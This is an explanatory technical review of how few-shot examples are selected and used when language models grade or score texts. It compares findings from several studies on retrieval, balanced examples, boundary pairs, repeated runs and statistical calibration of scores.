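| Rule | Which graded texts the judge sees | Depends on the new item? |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any texts from the pool | No |
| Nearest | The texts most similar to the new item | Yes |
| Spread | Texts that differ as much as possible from one another | Usually not |
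| Balanced | Equal numbers at each score or verdict | Usually not |
| Past errors | Texts that the judge once scored wrongly | Sometimes |
| Boundary pairs | Similar texts with different scores | Sometimes |

Developers can also combine rules, for example by retrieving the nearest text at each score. Retrieving rubrics instead of judged texts is a separate technique.

### Random texts or similar ones?

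*Language Models are Few-Shot Graders* (Zhao, Silva and Poulsen, 2025) compared prompts with the nearest examples, random examples and no examples. Three OpenAI models graded short student answers from 0 to 100. Each prompt with examples contained five graded answers to the same question. The table gives the root mean squared error for two of the models, which is the typical error in points, with large errors counted more heavily.

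| Student answers | Judge | No examples | Random | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data structures | GPT-4o | 20.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |
| Data structures | o1-preview | 21.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |
| Computer networks | GPT-4o | 26.8 | 21.3 | 18.6 |
| Computer networks | o1-preview | 20.6 | 16.6 | 17.5 |
| Science | GPT-4o | 31.8 | 28.0 | 25.2 |
| Science | o1-preview | 29.5 | 28.4 | 23.8 |

Nearest examples beat random ones in every case except o1-preview on computer networks. That model graded only a sample of 200 answers, so the exception may be noise. For GPT-4o, random examples alone produced 57% to 67% of the total improvement. Much of the benefit therefore came from seeing any graded answers to the same question.

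These prompts had no rubric or reference answer, so the examples had to supply both the grading standard and the correct answer. A judge that already has a good rubric may gain less from the examples.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Es, 2025) reports a less favorable result from a test that Ragas, a vendor of AI evaluation software, ran on about 200 items. Nine models decided whether AI-written answers covered the points in an expert's grading notes. Their F1 scores, which penalize both false alarms and misses, averaged 84.1 without examples, 84.3 with random examples, 84.7 with the nearest examples and 85.9 with a fixed set. Nearest examples beat the fixed set for only three of the nine models, and random examples beat it for four.

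Individual judges' scores changed a lot in both directions, which the averages don't show. With nearest examples, Claude 4 Opus rose from 86.0 to 95.2, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 89.5 to 79.5. Differences of a point or two between selection rules mean little on 200 items, but a ten-point fall is a good reason to test a rule on the judge that will use it.

The two studies' results may differ because of where their examples came from. Zhao and colleagues always took them from the same question. In the Ragas test, each item had its own question and notes, so the nearest example may often have answered a different question. In a related experiment described in *LLMs as Assessors* (2026), McKechnie and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing examples for a model that judges whether documents are relevant to a search. They recommended using many examples from the same search query,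 but they tested only one small Llama model.

### Similar words, different grades

Even among answers to the same question, the nearest text may have a different grade. Consider three answers to the question about sweating:

- "Sweat evaporates and takes heat from your skin."
- "Sweat evaporates and gives heat to your skin."
- "The water dries up and carries the warmth away."

The first and third answers are right, and the second has the physics backwards. But the first two share nearly all their words, so an embedding model may well place them closer together than the two correct answers. In *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading*, Chu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that similarity search often fails in this way to separate correct reasoning from a plausible misconception in the same vocabulary.

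Essays with similar meaning are even less useful as examples for judging spelling and grammar. On one of the two essay sets in *MADRAG*, agreement with human scores for language conventions was only 0.16 to 0.28, compared with 0.62 for a model trained on graded essays. *MADRAG* suggests that retrieval helps little when surface errors determine the score. But on the other set, GPT-4o reached 0.62 with the same method.

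Whether this problem matters depends on how often similar texts share a grade. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, studied a similar question in a different task, labeling political texts by category. Giving Mistral 7B, a small model, the nearest examples raised its F1 score from 0.40 to 0.55 on sentences from party manifestos and from 0.55 to 0.77 on reports of political violence. Random examples made the judges worse in all twelve comparisons.

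The researchers then removed the language model and gave each text the most common label among its retrieved examples, a method called nearest-neighbor voting. On the test data, this vote recovered 75% of the manifesto gain and 93% of the violence gain. The language model added most when the neighbors' labels were closely divided. When all the neighbors had the same label, the vote did as well as the language model or better.

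So retrieved examples can improve accuracy mainly by revealing the labels of similar texts. This should work less well for grading than for assigning political categories, because embeddings capture what a text is about better than how good it is. But it could still explain part of the gain Zhao and colleagues found, because their computer-network data has over 200 answers per question and many students probably wrote nearly the same thing.

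Any test of retrieved examples could easily include a nearest-neighbor vote, which predicts a new text's grade from the grades of the most similar examples. If the vote alone predicts the expert's grades well, the judge may be adding little. If it predicts them badly, the judge has to account for how the examples differ from the new text rather than copy their grades.

### Covering the scale

Another way to avoid five examples with the same grade is to choose examples from across the scale. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents software for building rubric-based judges. The software balances examples that meet a criterion with examples that don't. If four of five examples pass, the judge may infer that most answers pass and favor that verdict. Balancing removes this hint, but it could mislead the judge when 90% of answers do pass, because a balanced set makes failure look more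 common than it is.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash with five balanced examples on college chemistry answers. Accuracy rose from 78.0% without examples to 80.7% with them over 819 decisions, with 54 changing from wrong to right and 32 from right to wrong. Each student's answer required several decisions, so Rao and Callison-Burch didn't treat the decisions as independent and ran no significance test. Because the baseline had no examples, the result also can't show whether balancing them helped.

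*Specialists or Generalists?* (2026) gave an essay grader two examples at each score level, twelve in all. The grader's weighted kappa rose from 0.57 to 0.72, while its exact agreement with the human score rose only from 49% to 54%. Weighted kappa penalizes large errors most, so the examples probably helped mainly by preventing them.

*MADRAG* applies the same idea to each new essay. For every trait in the rubric, the program retrieves the most similar essay with a score of 1, the most similar with a score of 2, and so on. If no essay in the pool has a given score, the program skips it. This guarantees contrast whenever the pool contains essays with different scores for that trait, but the nearest essay with a rare score may not be very similar to the new one.

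In all twelve comparisons by Mishra and colleagues, retrieving two examples from every category did worse than retrieving the nearest examples overall and showing them without category definitions. But their manifesto data had 49 categories, so most of the examples were irrelevant to any one sentence. Covering every grade on a three-point scale would take far fewer examples.

*Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models for Automated Essay Scoring* (Kubesch, Huber and Havas, 2026) compared several of these rules. Llama 3.3 70B graded school-leaving exams from 1 to 5 with the official rubric.

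| Examples | Weighted kappa, final grade | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 20.8% |
| Nearest text | 0.48 | 30.8% |
| Four nearest texts | 0.47 | 27.9% |
| Seven nearest texts | 0.38 | 28.3% |
| Nearest text at each grade (five texts) | 0.46 | 28.9% |
| Two nearest at each grade (ten texts) | 0.34 | 30.2% |
| Fixed set: best, average and worst | 0.46 | 28.0% |

Every version with examples did better than the rubric alone. Using the nearest text, the nearest text at each grade, or a fixed set worked almost equally well, and adding more texts lowered kappa. Even the best version matched the human grade less than a third of the time.

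These data aren't enough to show which rule is best. There were only 101 usable exams, and the reported percentages fit totals of 78 exams for the nearest-text version and 100 for the fixed set, so the two versions seem to have graded different sets of exams. The fixed examples also apparently came from the same 101 exams, so the judge may have seen graded copies of a few exams while grading those same exams.

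### Two rules called Vote-k

A developer can choose texts that cover the range of things people write, rather than the range of grades. The best-known method is Vote-k, a name researchers use for two different rules.

Su, Kasai and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners*, designed the original to decide which texts people should label in the first place. Every unlabeled text votes for the texts most similar to it, and a text that many others resemble gets many votes. To prevent all the choices from coming from one crowded group, a vote loses weight once its voter has a similar text among those already chosen:

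score(u) = Σ 10^(−m(v)), summed over the texts v that vote for u

Here m(v) is the number of chosen texts that v also voted for. A voter counts fully if it voted for no chosen texts, a tenth if it voted for one, and a hundredth if it voted for two. The program repeatedly picks the text with the highest score. After choosing a tenth of the texts it needs this way, it has a language model label the unchosen texts and groups them by the model's confidence. It picks the rest of the texts it needs from these groups, skipping the one with the highest confidence. Once people have labeled the chosen texts, the program retrieves the nearest ones for each new item.

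Choosing 100 texts to label with Vote-k beat choosing them at random by an average of 5.2 percentage points over ten tasks, such as detecting sentiment and answering questions. The advantage disappeared when the program then drew examples at random from the labeled texts. None of the tasks involved judging quality, and the models are now old, but the method fits a common situation, such as that of a teacher who has 500 ungraded answers and time to grade only 50.

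Chu and colleagues use the name for a simpler rule, which picks one fixed set whose closest members are as far apart as possible. This ensures variety, but it doesn't use grades and tends to separate the similar texts that would make a boundary pair.

### Learning from the judge's mistakes

*ALLURE* (Hasanbeig, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) takes its examples from the judge's errors, whereas the rules so far don't take into account what the judge already gets right. GPT-4 marked other models' answers to planning puzzles as correct or incorrect, and a program compared its marks with the known solutions. Whenever GPT-4 was wrong, the program stored the answer with the right mark. A person checked this example, and later prompts for the same kind of puzzle included it.

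The researchers sorted GPT-4's errors by cause. Some answers had fooled it because they were partly right, some because they contained keywords from the puzzle, and others because they were long, repetitive or unintelligible. With all the stored examples, GPT-4 made 19 errors on 504 answers. It made 62 without the keyword examples, but only 23 without the examples of long answers.

Adding more examples did not always help. Performance fell as the set grew to about 30 examples, but with 45 it was better than at the start. Past errors are also specific to the judge that made them. A newer model may no longer make GPT-4's mistakes, so the developer would need to collect errors again after each change of model.

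Two studies of text classification combine this idea with retrieval. *Ambiguity-Aware In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (Gao, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to find similar texts that could resolve the model's uncertainty about a new item. The most useful examples were texts that the model had previously misclassified and that lay on the boundary between its candidate labels for the new item.

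*MarginSel* (2025) asks the model to list every label that might fit the new text, then retrieves labeled texts for which the model gave the same list. If this method were used for grading, a judge unsure whether an answer deserves a 1 or a 2 would see other answers it had been unsure about in the same way, together with their true grades. The method requires an extra model call for each new item and running the model once over the whole pool of labeled texts.

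### How GUIDE builds a set from boundary pairs

Chu and colleagues' system, GUIDE, applies the idea of a boundary to grading. It searches for a set of 4 to 16 examples that makes the judge accurate, and it steers the search towards pairs of similar answers with different grades. Two examples eᵢ and eⱼ form a boundary pair if

cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) ≥ 0.7 and grade(eᵢ) ≠ grade(eⱼ)

The embeddings cover each answer together with its rationale, so the similarity score also depends on how the rationales are worded.

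GUIDE starts with a set of graded answers. Experts wrote the rationales for some of them, and GPT-4o-mini writes the rest. GUIDE then searches for good examples five times, rewriting the rationales after each search except the last.

GUIDE starts its search with random sets of examples. It puts each set in GPT-4o-mini's prompt, has the model grade validation answers, which are kept aside for tuning, and records the accuracy. It then creates new candidates by changing the best set so far. The add operator takes an example already in the set and adds a similar answer whose grade is one point higher or lower. If the set contains "The sweat dries off your skin, so you cool down", with a grade of 1, the operator might add a similar answer with a grade of 2. The swap operator replaces the original example with the similar answer, so the set doesn't grow. Other candidates come from smaller random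 changes, new random sets and the experts' original examples.

Testing every candidate would need too many calls to the language model. GUIDE therefore uses Bayesian optimization, a method for finding good options with few trials. A statistical model, called a Gaussian process, predicts how well each untested set will do and how uncertain that prediction is. GUIDE then tests the set with the highest expected improvement:

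EI = (μ − g⁺) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), with z = (μ − g⁺) / σ

Here μ is the predicted score, σ its uncertainty and g⁺ the best score so far. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z.

Suppose the best score so far is 0.70. One candidate has a predicted score of 0.71 with an uncertainty of 0.01, and another has 0.68 with an uncertainty of 0.05. Their expected improvements are about 0.0108 and 0.0115, so GUIDE tests the second, which has a lower predicted score but a greater chance of being much better. It tests 32 sets per round, 160 in total.

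The score combines accuracy on the validation set, a preference for fewer examples and a reward for boundary pairs. The weights vary at random during the search, but accuracy always has a weight of at least 0.25 and boundary pairs never more than 0.15. At the end of a round, GUIDE keeps the most accurate set and uses boundary pairs only to break ties, so a set with no boundary pairs can win if it gets one more answer right. Ties are probably common, because some validation sets contain only about 35 answers.

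### Rationales that rule out the neighboring grades

After each search except the last, GPT-4o-mini writes new rationales for all the graded answers, using the best set as a guide. The prompt includes the correct grade, and the model must explain why the answer earned that grade and not the ones next to it. For a grade of 1, it must explain why the answer deserves more than a 0 and what it lacks for a 2.

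An ordinary rationale for the weaker answer about sweating might be "Shows some understanding of evaporation." A contrastive one would be "This scores above 0 because it describes evaporation, but below 2 because it leaves out the heat." The contrastive rationale gives the judge a test to apply to the next answer.

The new rationales join the pool, so the next round can choose among several explanations for the same answer. Because the model knows the grade in advance, it will also write a plausible rationale for a grade that the teacher got wrong. The whole search typically costs $5 to $8 per question, and the same examples are then reused for every new answer.

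### GUIDE's results

Chu and colleagues tested GUIDE on physics, chemistry and teacher-education answers. The physics dataset has 314 high-school responses, each marked on whether it meets each of 11 criteria. The other two datasets each have four grading tasks scored from 0 to 2, with 163 to 184 responses per chemistry task and 229 to 236 per teacher-education task. They used three fifths of each dataset as the pool, one fifth for tuning and one fifth for testing.

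All methods used GPT-4o-mini with the same rubric and instructions. BRIDGE, the strongest alternative, also searches for accurate sets and generates new examples from them, but it doesn't search for boundary pairs or write contrastive rationales.

| Examples | Physics: correct | Chemistry: correct | Chemistry: off by one | Teacher education: correct | Teacher education: off by one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
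| Unoptimized fixed set | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Random fixed set | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.59 | about 0.38 |
| Nearest, for each item | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Spread (the simpler Vote-k) | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| BRIDGE | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| GUIDE | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.28 |

GUIDE had the highest accuracy and weighted kappa on all three datasets. Its kappas were 0.62, 0.59 and 0.67, compared with 0.42, 0.39 and 0.54 for the unoptimized fixed set. Judges given the nearest examples were less accurate than those given the unoptimized set in chemistry and teacher education. In teacher education, they were also less accurate than judges given random examples. The judges here already had a rubric, unlike those in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

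Chu and colleagues stress that GUIDE made the fewest errors between neighboring grades, but this adds little to the accuracy figures because almost every error in these datasets was off by exactly one grade. In physics, where the only grades are 0 and 1, accuracy and the neighboring-grade error rate should add up to 1. The paper reports 0.90 and 0.19 for BRIDGE in physics, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong.

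### How much of the gain comes from contrast?

GUIDE differs from the unoptimized set in several ways at once. It uses validation data to choose the best of many sets, adds generated rationales and favors boundary pairs. Physics had no expert examples, so the "unoptimized set" there was probably just the rubric.

Comparing BRIDGE with GUIDE gives a rough idea of how much contrast adds, because BRIDGE has the search but not the focus on boundaries. If we take BRIDGE's reported accuracy at face value, it achieved 16 of GUIDE's 18 points of improvement in physics, 7 of 11 in chemistry and 7 of 12 in teacher education. The remaining 2, 4 and 5 points would then come from boundary pairs, contrastive rationales and any other differences between the two systems.

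These remaining gains are also uncertain. The chemistry test sets contain about 35 responses each, so a four-point advantage across the four tasks amounts to five or six grades. In teacher education, a five-point advantage is about nine grades out of 187. If GUIDE and BRIDGE differed in correctness on 20% of responses, reliably detecting a five-point gain would require about 625 independent responses. By the same calculation, detecting GUIDE's 12-point gain over the fixed set would require about 107. The evidence that tuning the examples helps is therefore much stronger than the evidence that boundary pairs help.

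Chu and colleagues attribute much of GUIDE's success to the contrastive rationales. They mention ablation studies, which remove one part of a system at a time, but report no results from them. A more direct test would keep the selected answers fixed and replace the contrastive rationales with ordinary ones. A second test would keep the contrastive rationales but choose answers without regard to boundaries.

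### One set for everyone, or new examples each time?

GUIDE uses similarity to build its set of examples, but it doesn't retrieve new ones for each answer. It grades every student's answer with the same examples, so a teacher can read them all before using the judge, and differences between students' scores can't come from differences in the examples. However, 16 examples can't cover every mistake students make.

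Evidence is mixed on whether retrieving examples for each item improves grading. Retrieval worked well in Zhao and colleagues' study, which had many answers to the same question and no rubric. In the Austrian exams, retrieving the nearest text worked about as well as using the fixed set, and in the Ragas test the fixed set did slightly better on average. None of these comparisons measured whether retrieval made scores less consistent from one sample of the pool to another. When the rubric is clear, a fixed set that covers the scale is a reasonable starting point, and retrieval is worth using only if it grades better on the developer's own data.

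Retrieval may work better when it includes contrasting examples. *Comparable Demonstrations are Important in In-Context Learning* (2023) tested examples for sentiment analysis and another language task. Similar examples helped mainly when the new texts came from the same source as the examples, such as film reviews, while contrasting examples helped mainly with texts from other sources. Combining the two gave the best balance. For grading, this suggests that contrast might matter most when a new class writes differently from the class that supplied the examples.

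*MADRAG*'s rule comes close to such a combination, but it doesn't guarantee boundary pairs. Two essays that each have a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the new essay can have a similarity to each other as low as 2 × 0.9² − 1 = 0.62, which is below GUIDE's threshold of 0.7. A program could avoid this by first retrieving the graded text nearest to the new one, and then, from the texts with a neighboring grade, the one most similar to that first text. The judge would see a close match and a small difference that changed the grade. None of these studies tested that rule.

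## Does a good and a bad example together help more than one alone?

A second example lengthens the prompt, so it is worth including only if it improves the judge's scoring. In the most direct test so far, it made no clear difference. Lail and Markham showed GPT-5.4 a good example, a bad example, one of each or none, and its accuracy varied by only about two points. But they measured only whether the judge could pick the best of several answers to the same question. Developers also hope that examples will make a score of 7 mean the same thing from one question to the next, which requires a different test.

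### One good, one bad or one of each

The items came from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a published test of reward models, which score replies so that another model can learn from the scores. Its prompts come mostly from real users, and most have one correct reply and three wrong ones. A wrong reply may contain a factual error, reach the wrong mathematical result, go off topic, mishandle a harmful request or break an instruction such as "Answer without the letter u". Picking a reply at random would be right 25% of the time.

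Lail and Markham used 1,753 of these items. GPT-5.4 separately rated each of the four replies from 1 to 10, with its reasoning mode off and the temperature at 1. The judge got an item right only if it gave the correct reply the highest score, and a tie for first place counted as a mistake.

To add an example, the program picked another item at random from the same category, such as mathematics or safety. The good example was that item's correct reply, and the bad example was a wrong reply. GPT-5.4 scored the example once, and the prompt showed the question, the reply and this score, without a rationale. In another version, the example came from a different category.

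| Example in the prompt | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, average of eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Good | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Bad | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One of each | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| From another category | 72.4% | 81.7% |

In a single run, the pair did slightly better than the good example alone and slightly worse than the bad one alone. The 95% confidence interval for the baseline is 2.1 points either way. The bad example's gain of 2.1 points is borderline. In an item-by-item comparison of about 1,730 usable items, it exceeds the noise only if the example changed fewer than about 20% of the outcomes between right and wrong. The other gains, of 0.7 to 1.1 points, are too small to distinguish from chance. Lowering the temperature to zero without adding any example raised accuracy by 0.8 points, about as much as the good example did.

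The differences among the kinds of example are even less certain. The bad example alone scored one point higher than the pair. If one version was right and the other wrong on 20% of items, detecting a gap that small would take about 15,700 items, nine times as many as the test had.

Lail and Markham suggest that a bad example may help because the judge can more easily distinguish a new reply from a known bad one. However, the prompt showed only GPT-5.4's score for the example, without saying that the example was bad, and GPT-5.4 often scored a wrong reply at least as high as the correct one. Some bad examples therefore probably carried an 8 or a 9, and some pairs probably showed little contrast. Pairs with reliable scores could work better.

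### Scoring the same reply eight times

Averaging eight runs without an example raised accuracy by 9.8 points. Most of that gain came from the second run, which raised accuracy by 5.6 points to 77.3%, more than twice the gain from the best example. A third run raised it to 78.4%. Eight runs cost about five times as much as one, because the developer pays for the prompt only once but for all eight replies.

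Averaging works because random errors partly cancel. If the errors in different runs are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, which measures their typical size, the error in an average of k runs has a standard deviation of

σₖ = σ / √k

In Yagubyan's experiment, single scores had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points, while the average gap between competing replies was only 0.19 to 0.36 points. If two replies' expected scores differ by 0.36 points, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of 0.60 × √2, or about 0.85. The better reply then scores higher about 66% of the time, assuming the errors follow a normal curve. Averaging eight scores for each reply reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 0.30 and raises that figure to about 88%.

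This only works if the runs differ. At temperature zero, GPT-5.4's scores still varied, but less, and eight runs raised accuracy only from 72.5% to 77.1%.

The rule about ties also accounts for part of the gain. GPT-5.4 had a tie for first place on 20.4% of items with one run and on 4.5% with eight, because two averages of eight whole numbers are seldom exactly equal. If every tie in the single run was between the correct reply and one wrong reply, tossing a coin would have settled half of them correctly and raised accuracy to 81.9% without extra runs. The real figure would be lower, because some ties involve three replies or only wrong ones. Under this rule, anything that spreads the scores out will raise accuracy, even if the judge is no better at assessing quality. Adding an example could have raised accuracy by a point or two in this way.

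### One sentence of instructions

Lail and Markham also added one sentence to the prompt for each category. For mathematics, they told the judge to focus on whether the reasoning is valid, the steps are correct and the final answer is accurate. They fixed the wording before running any experiments. These sentences raised accuracy to 74.7% with one run and 83.6% with eight, the best result for GPT-5.4. In mathematics, single-run accuracy rose from 61.2% to 73.2%.

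The standard deviation of a reply's repeated scores was about 0.3 points with or without the sentence. So the improvement came from moving the average scores in the right direction, which repeated scoring alone can't do.

Combining the sentence with a bad example gave lower accuracy than using the sentence alone. With eight runs, accuracy fell by one point to 82.6% for GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper model, it fell from 81.5% to 79.2%, which eliminated the sentence's benefit. Averaging and the added sentences also helped two Claude models, but Lail and Markham tested the examples only with GPT models.

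They conclude that the techniques that worked did so mainly by controlling noise. In their view, an example makes the judge use the scale more consistently. An example from another category worked about as well as one from the same category, which suggests that the judge wasn't learning about the subject. They argue that an example no longer helps once eight runs have removed most of the noise.

### A shift that cancels out

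This conclusion treats unsteady use of the scale as random noise. A judge can also use the scale differently for different questions in a way that doesn't change from run to run. It might be generous about travel advice, for instance, and harsh about proofs. A simple model separates the two problems:

s = q + b + e

Here s is a reply's score, q is its quality, b is a shift that applies to every reply to the same question, and e is random noise. Subtracting the scores of two replies to one question gives

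s₁ − s₂ = (q₁ − q₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

The shift b cancels out when two replies to the same question are compared, so it doesn't affect which one wins. Removing it therefore can't improve accuracy on a test that only ranks replies to the same question. When the replies answer different questions, the difference between the two questions' shifts remains, no matter how many runs are averaged.

Suppose the judge scores replies to question A one point too high and replies to question B two points too low. The table shows one noisy run, the average of many runs, and the same noisy run after a perfect anchor has removed both shifts.

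| Reply | True quality | One run | Average of many runs | One run, shifts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, better | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| A, worse | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| B, better | 8 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| B, worse | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Questions ranked correctly | | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Average error, in points | | 1.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

Averaging doubles the judge's accuracy on the benchmark's measure but barely reduces its average error. The anchor leaves accuracy unchanged but cuts the average error by more than half. If the pass mark is 6, using the averaged scores would wrongly pass the worse reply to A, which deserves a 5, and wrongly fail the worse reply to B, which deserves a 6.

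So Lail and Markham's results can't show whether examples make scores comparable across questions. Their finding that examples become redundant after averaging concerns the noise e, not the shift b.

The model leaves out some important factors. If it were complete, enough averaging would bring accuracy close to 100%, but accuracy was levelling off at 81.4% after seven runs and 81.5% after eight. GPT-5.4 must therefore also make consistent mistakes about individual replies, such as overlooking the same algebra error every time. The added sentence seems to have corrected some of these. The benchmark measures such corrections, but the examples produced none distinguishable from noise.

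The shift also doesn't cancel completely because the scores are whole numbers. If a generous shift raises two replies to 10, they tie and the judge gets the item wrong. An example that lowers all the scores could then separate them.

### An anchor that moves

The way Lail and Markham chose their examples could even have made scores less comparable. Each question got a different random example, and the example's score came from the judge, so it already contained a shift and noise:

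s(example) = q(example) + b(example) + e(example)

Suppose the judge sees an example of quality 6 that it once overrated as an 8. If it scores the new reply by comparison with the example, a reply of quality 6 will also get an 8. For the next question, the random example might be one of quality 6 that the judge underrated as a 4, so a reply of quality 6 would get a 4. In each case, the scoring error from the example replaces the shift in scores that the question itself would have caused. Neither shift changes the ranking of replies to the same question, so accuracy on the benchmark would look the same.

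Showing the judge the same examples for every question should help, because every score then has the same reference points. Taking the examples' scores from people who used one scale throughout should also help, because those scores won't reflect shifts in the judge's own scoring.

One could do a rough check with the existing scores, without new labels, by counting how often each correct reply scores higher than the wrong replies to other questions in the same category. In the table above, the better reply to B and the worse reply to A have the same averaged score, although their true qualities are 8 and 5. If an example reduced the shifts, correct replies would score higher in more of these comparisons. Some questions are harder to answer well than others, so even a perfect judge might not score the correct reply higher every time.

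### Ranking and scale in measurement theory

Researchers who study exams have long separated these two kinds of error. Generalizability theory is a method for dividing the variation in scores among its causes. It distinguishes relative error, which changes the order of the scores, from absolute error, which also includes shifts that raise or lower all of them together. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) applies this theory to LLM judges, using 7,200 simulated ratings of language learners' written requests.

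With one prompt wording, one model and one run, the dependability of the simulated scores was 0.74 for ranking and 0.67 for absolute levels, where 1 is perfect. Five runs raised these figures only to 0.78 and 0.71. One run with each combination of four wordings and three models raised them to 0.93 and 0.90, because this also averages out differences between wordings and models. These numbers only illustrate the method, since Kishore chose the error sizes in advance. The shifts in this example come from prompts and models, not from questions as in the model described above.

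*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) includes a term for the question itself in its model of LLM judges' scores. When two AI systems answer the same questions, this term drops out of the formula for the error in comparing them. The remaining error comes from how differently each system does on particular questions, how differently each judge treats particular systems, and noise. The cancellation helps someone comparing two chatbots because it removes a source of error. It is a problem only when someone uses the same comparison to test whether scores have a stable meaning.

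### When scores improve and rankings don't

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports such a split on physics essays. Five models marked 55 scripts, and their combined marks were off by an average of 13.4 marks without help and 12.9 with the mark scheme. The models systematically marked too low without anchors, and adding anchors to the scheme cut the error to 3.2 marks. But the rank correlation between the anchored marks and the human marks was only 0.03, so the models' ordering of the essays was close to random.

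A test like RewardBench 2 would have recorded almost none of this improvement. The improvement is also less impressive than it looks, because a judge that gave every essay the average human mark could appear accurate, as could the judge that always answers 7. The anchors may have taught the models little more than the typical mark. The human markers also ranked these essays unreliably, which would keep even a good judge's correlation with them low.

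Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested sentiment and toxicity ratings using example sentences that people had rated consistently and that fell near particular points on the scale. Judges overrated toxicity most on a scale from −3 to 3, by an average of 0.31 points after conversion to a 1–7 scale. This is probably because 0 suggests "neutral" when it is only the midpoint. Detailed prompts helped mostly by reducing this error.

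Three examples and somewhat fuller instructions raised the judges' agreement with people on toxicity only from 0.910 to 0.916. The longest prompt, which also described the points on the scale in words, raised it to 0.941. Anchoring seems to matter most when it's unclear what a score means, and a written description may clarify that as well as an example can. The judges rated every sentence on the same question, how toxic it was, so the results don't show what happens when the questions differ.

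### Putting questions on one scale with statistics

Developers can also correct for the shift after the judge has finished. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) does this for search results, where the judge assesses how relevant a document is to a query.

The judge first compares documents for the same query in groups of ten. A statistical model called Bradley–Terry then turns the comparisons into a score θ for each document. The probability of preferring document 1 to document 2 depends only on θ₁ − θ₂, so adding 5 to every score for a query wouldn't change these probabilities. The scores therefore rank the documents for one query but can't be compared across queries.

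The judge then answers five yes-or-no questions about each document. The easiest asks whether its topic is clearly related to the query, and a harder one asks whether it directly answers the query. The questions are the same for all queries, so they can link the separate scales. Schmidt and colleagues borrow a method from educational testing, item response theory, in which test-takers' answers to shared questions place them on one scale. Here the documents take the test:

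P(document passes criterion c) = σ(γ_c (τθ + α − β_c)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Each criterion c has a difficulty β_c and a sharpness γ_c, which are the same for every query. The offset α and the stretch τ are specific to each query. The calibrated score is τθ + α, and a document whose calibrated score equals β_c has a 50% chance of passing criterion c.

Suppose the best documents for two queries both have θ = 2, and τ is 1 for both. The first document passes the "direct answer" criterion half the time. In one of the fitted models, that criterion has a difficulty of 0.71, so the document's calibrated score is 0.71 and its query's offset is −1.29. The second document passes only the easier "related topic" criterion half the time. That criterion has a difficulty of −2.57, so the offset is −4.57. The documents had the same score before calibration, but the second has only about a 2% chance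 of passing the "direct answer" criterion.

Schmidt and colleagues checked the scores against 7,080 grades from 46 people who didn't see the scores. The correlation between each query's average document score and its average human grade rose from 0.538 to 0.795 after calibration. The order of the documents for each query stayed the same, because τ is always positive and adding α moves every score equally. Calibration would therefore have shown no gain on a benchmark that ranks answers to the same question.

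The stretch τ varied about threefold between queries, so a gap of one point before calibration could mean a large difference in relevance for one query and a small one for another. The model with a single shift b is too simple here, because an anchor would have to correct both the level of the scores and their spacing. One example can fix only a single point on the scale, but two with different scores could in principle also show how far apart scores should be. This is a reason to expect a pair to help, but Lail and Markham couldn't have tested it by ranking answers to one question.

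The statistical method needs many calls to the judge and a set of criteria that make sense for every question. Different queries can easily share criteria for relevance, but a poem and a proof may have few useful criteria in common. The questions given to the human graders also resembled the criteria by design, which probably raised the correlation. Schmidt and colleagues didn't compare their method with examples in the prompt.

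### Good, bad and middling texts in other experiments

Few other studies vary good, bad and paired examples separately. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) did so for a different task, in which a model must answer questions about dates and events or say there is no answer. It gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, prompts with positive examples, negative examples, both or neither. Negative examples made the model decline to answer more often, whether or not the question had an answer. Positive examples alone worked almost as well as both kinds together.

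If judges react similarly, a bad example alone could make them harsher without making them better at telling good work from bad. That would be another shift that leaves rankings unchanged but affects who passes an exam. However, a small model's tendency to decline to answer is weak evidence about how GPT-5.4 grades essays.

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) directly studies the quality of a comparison text. Some benchmarks rank chatbots by comparing each one's replies with those of a single reference model, called the anchor. Unlike a scored example, the anchor's reply to the same prompt comes without a score. The researchers tried 22 models as the anchor on 750 prompts, with five LLM judges.

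Very strong and very weak anchors worked worst. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model, beat every rival on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and losses to o3 show little about which of the other models is better. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking based on o3 had a correlation of 0.82 with the ranking from comparing all the models directly. The ranking based on Gemma 3 27B, a mid-strength anchor, had a correlation of 0.96.

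If verdicts are only wins and losses, and a share p of models beats the anchor on a prompt, two models picked at random get different verdicts with probability of about 2p(1 − p). This is 50% when half the models beat the anchor and 18% when a tenth do.

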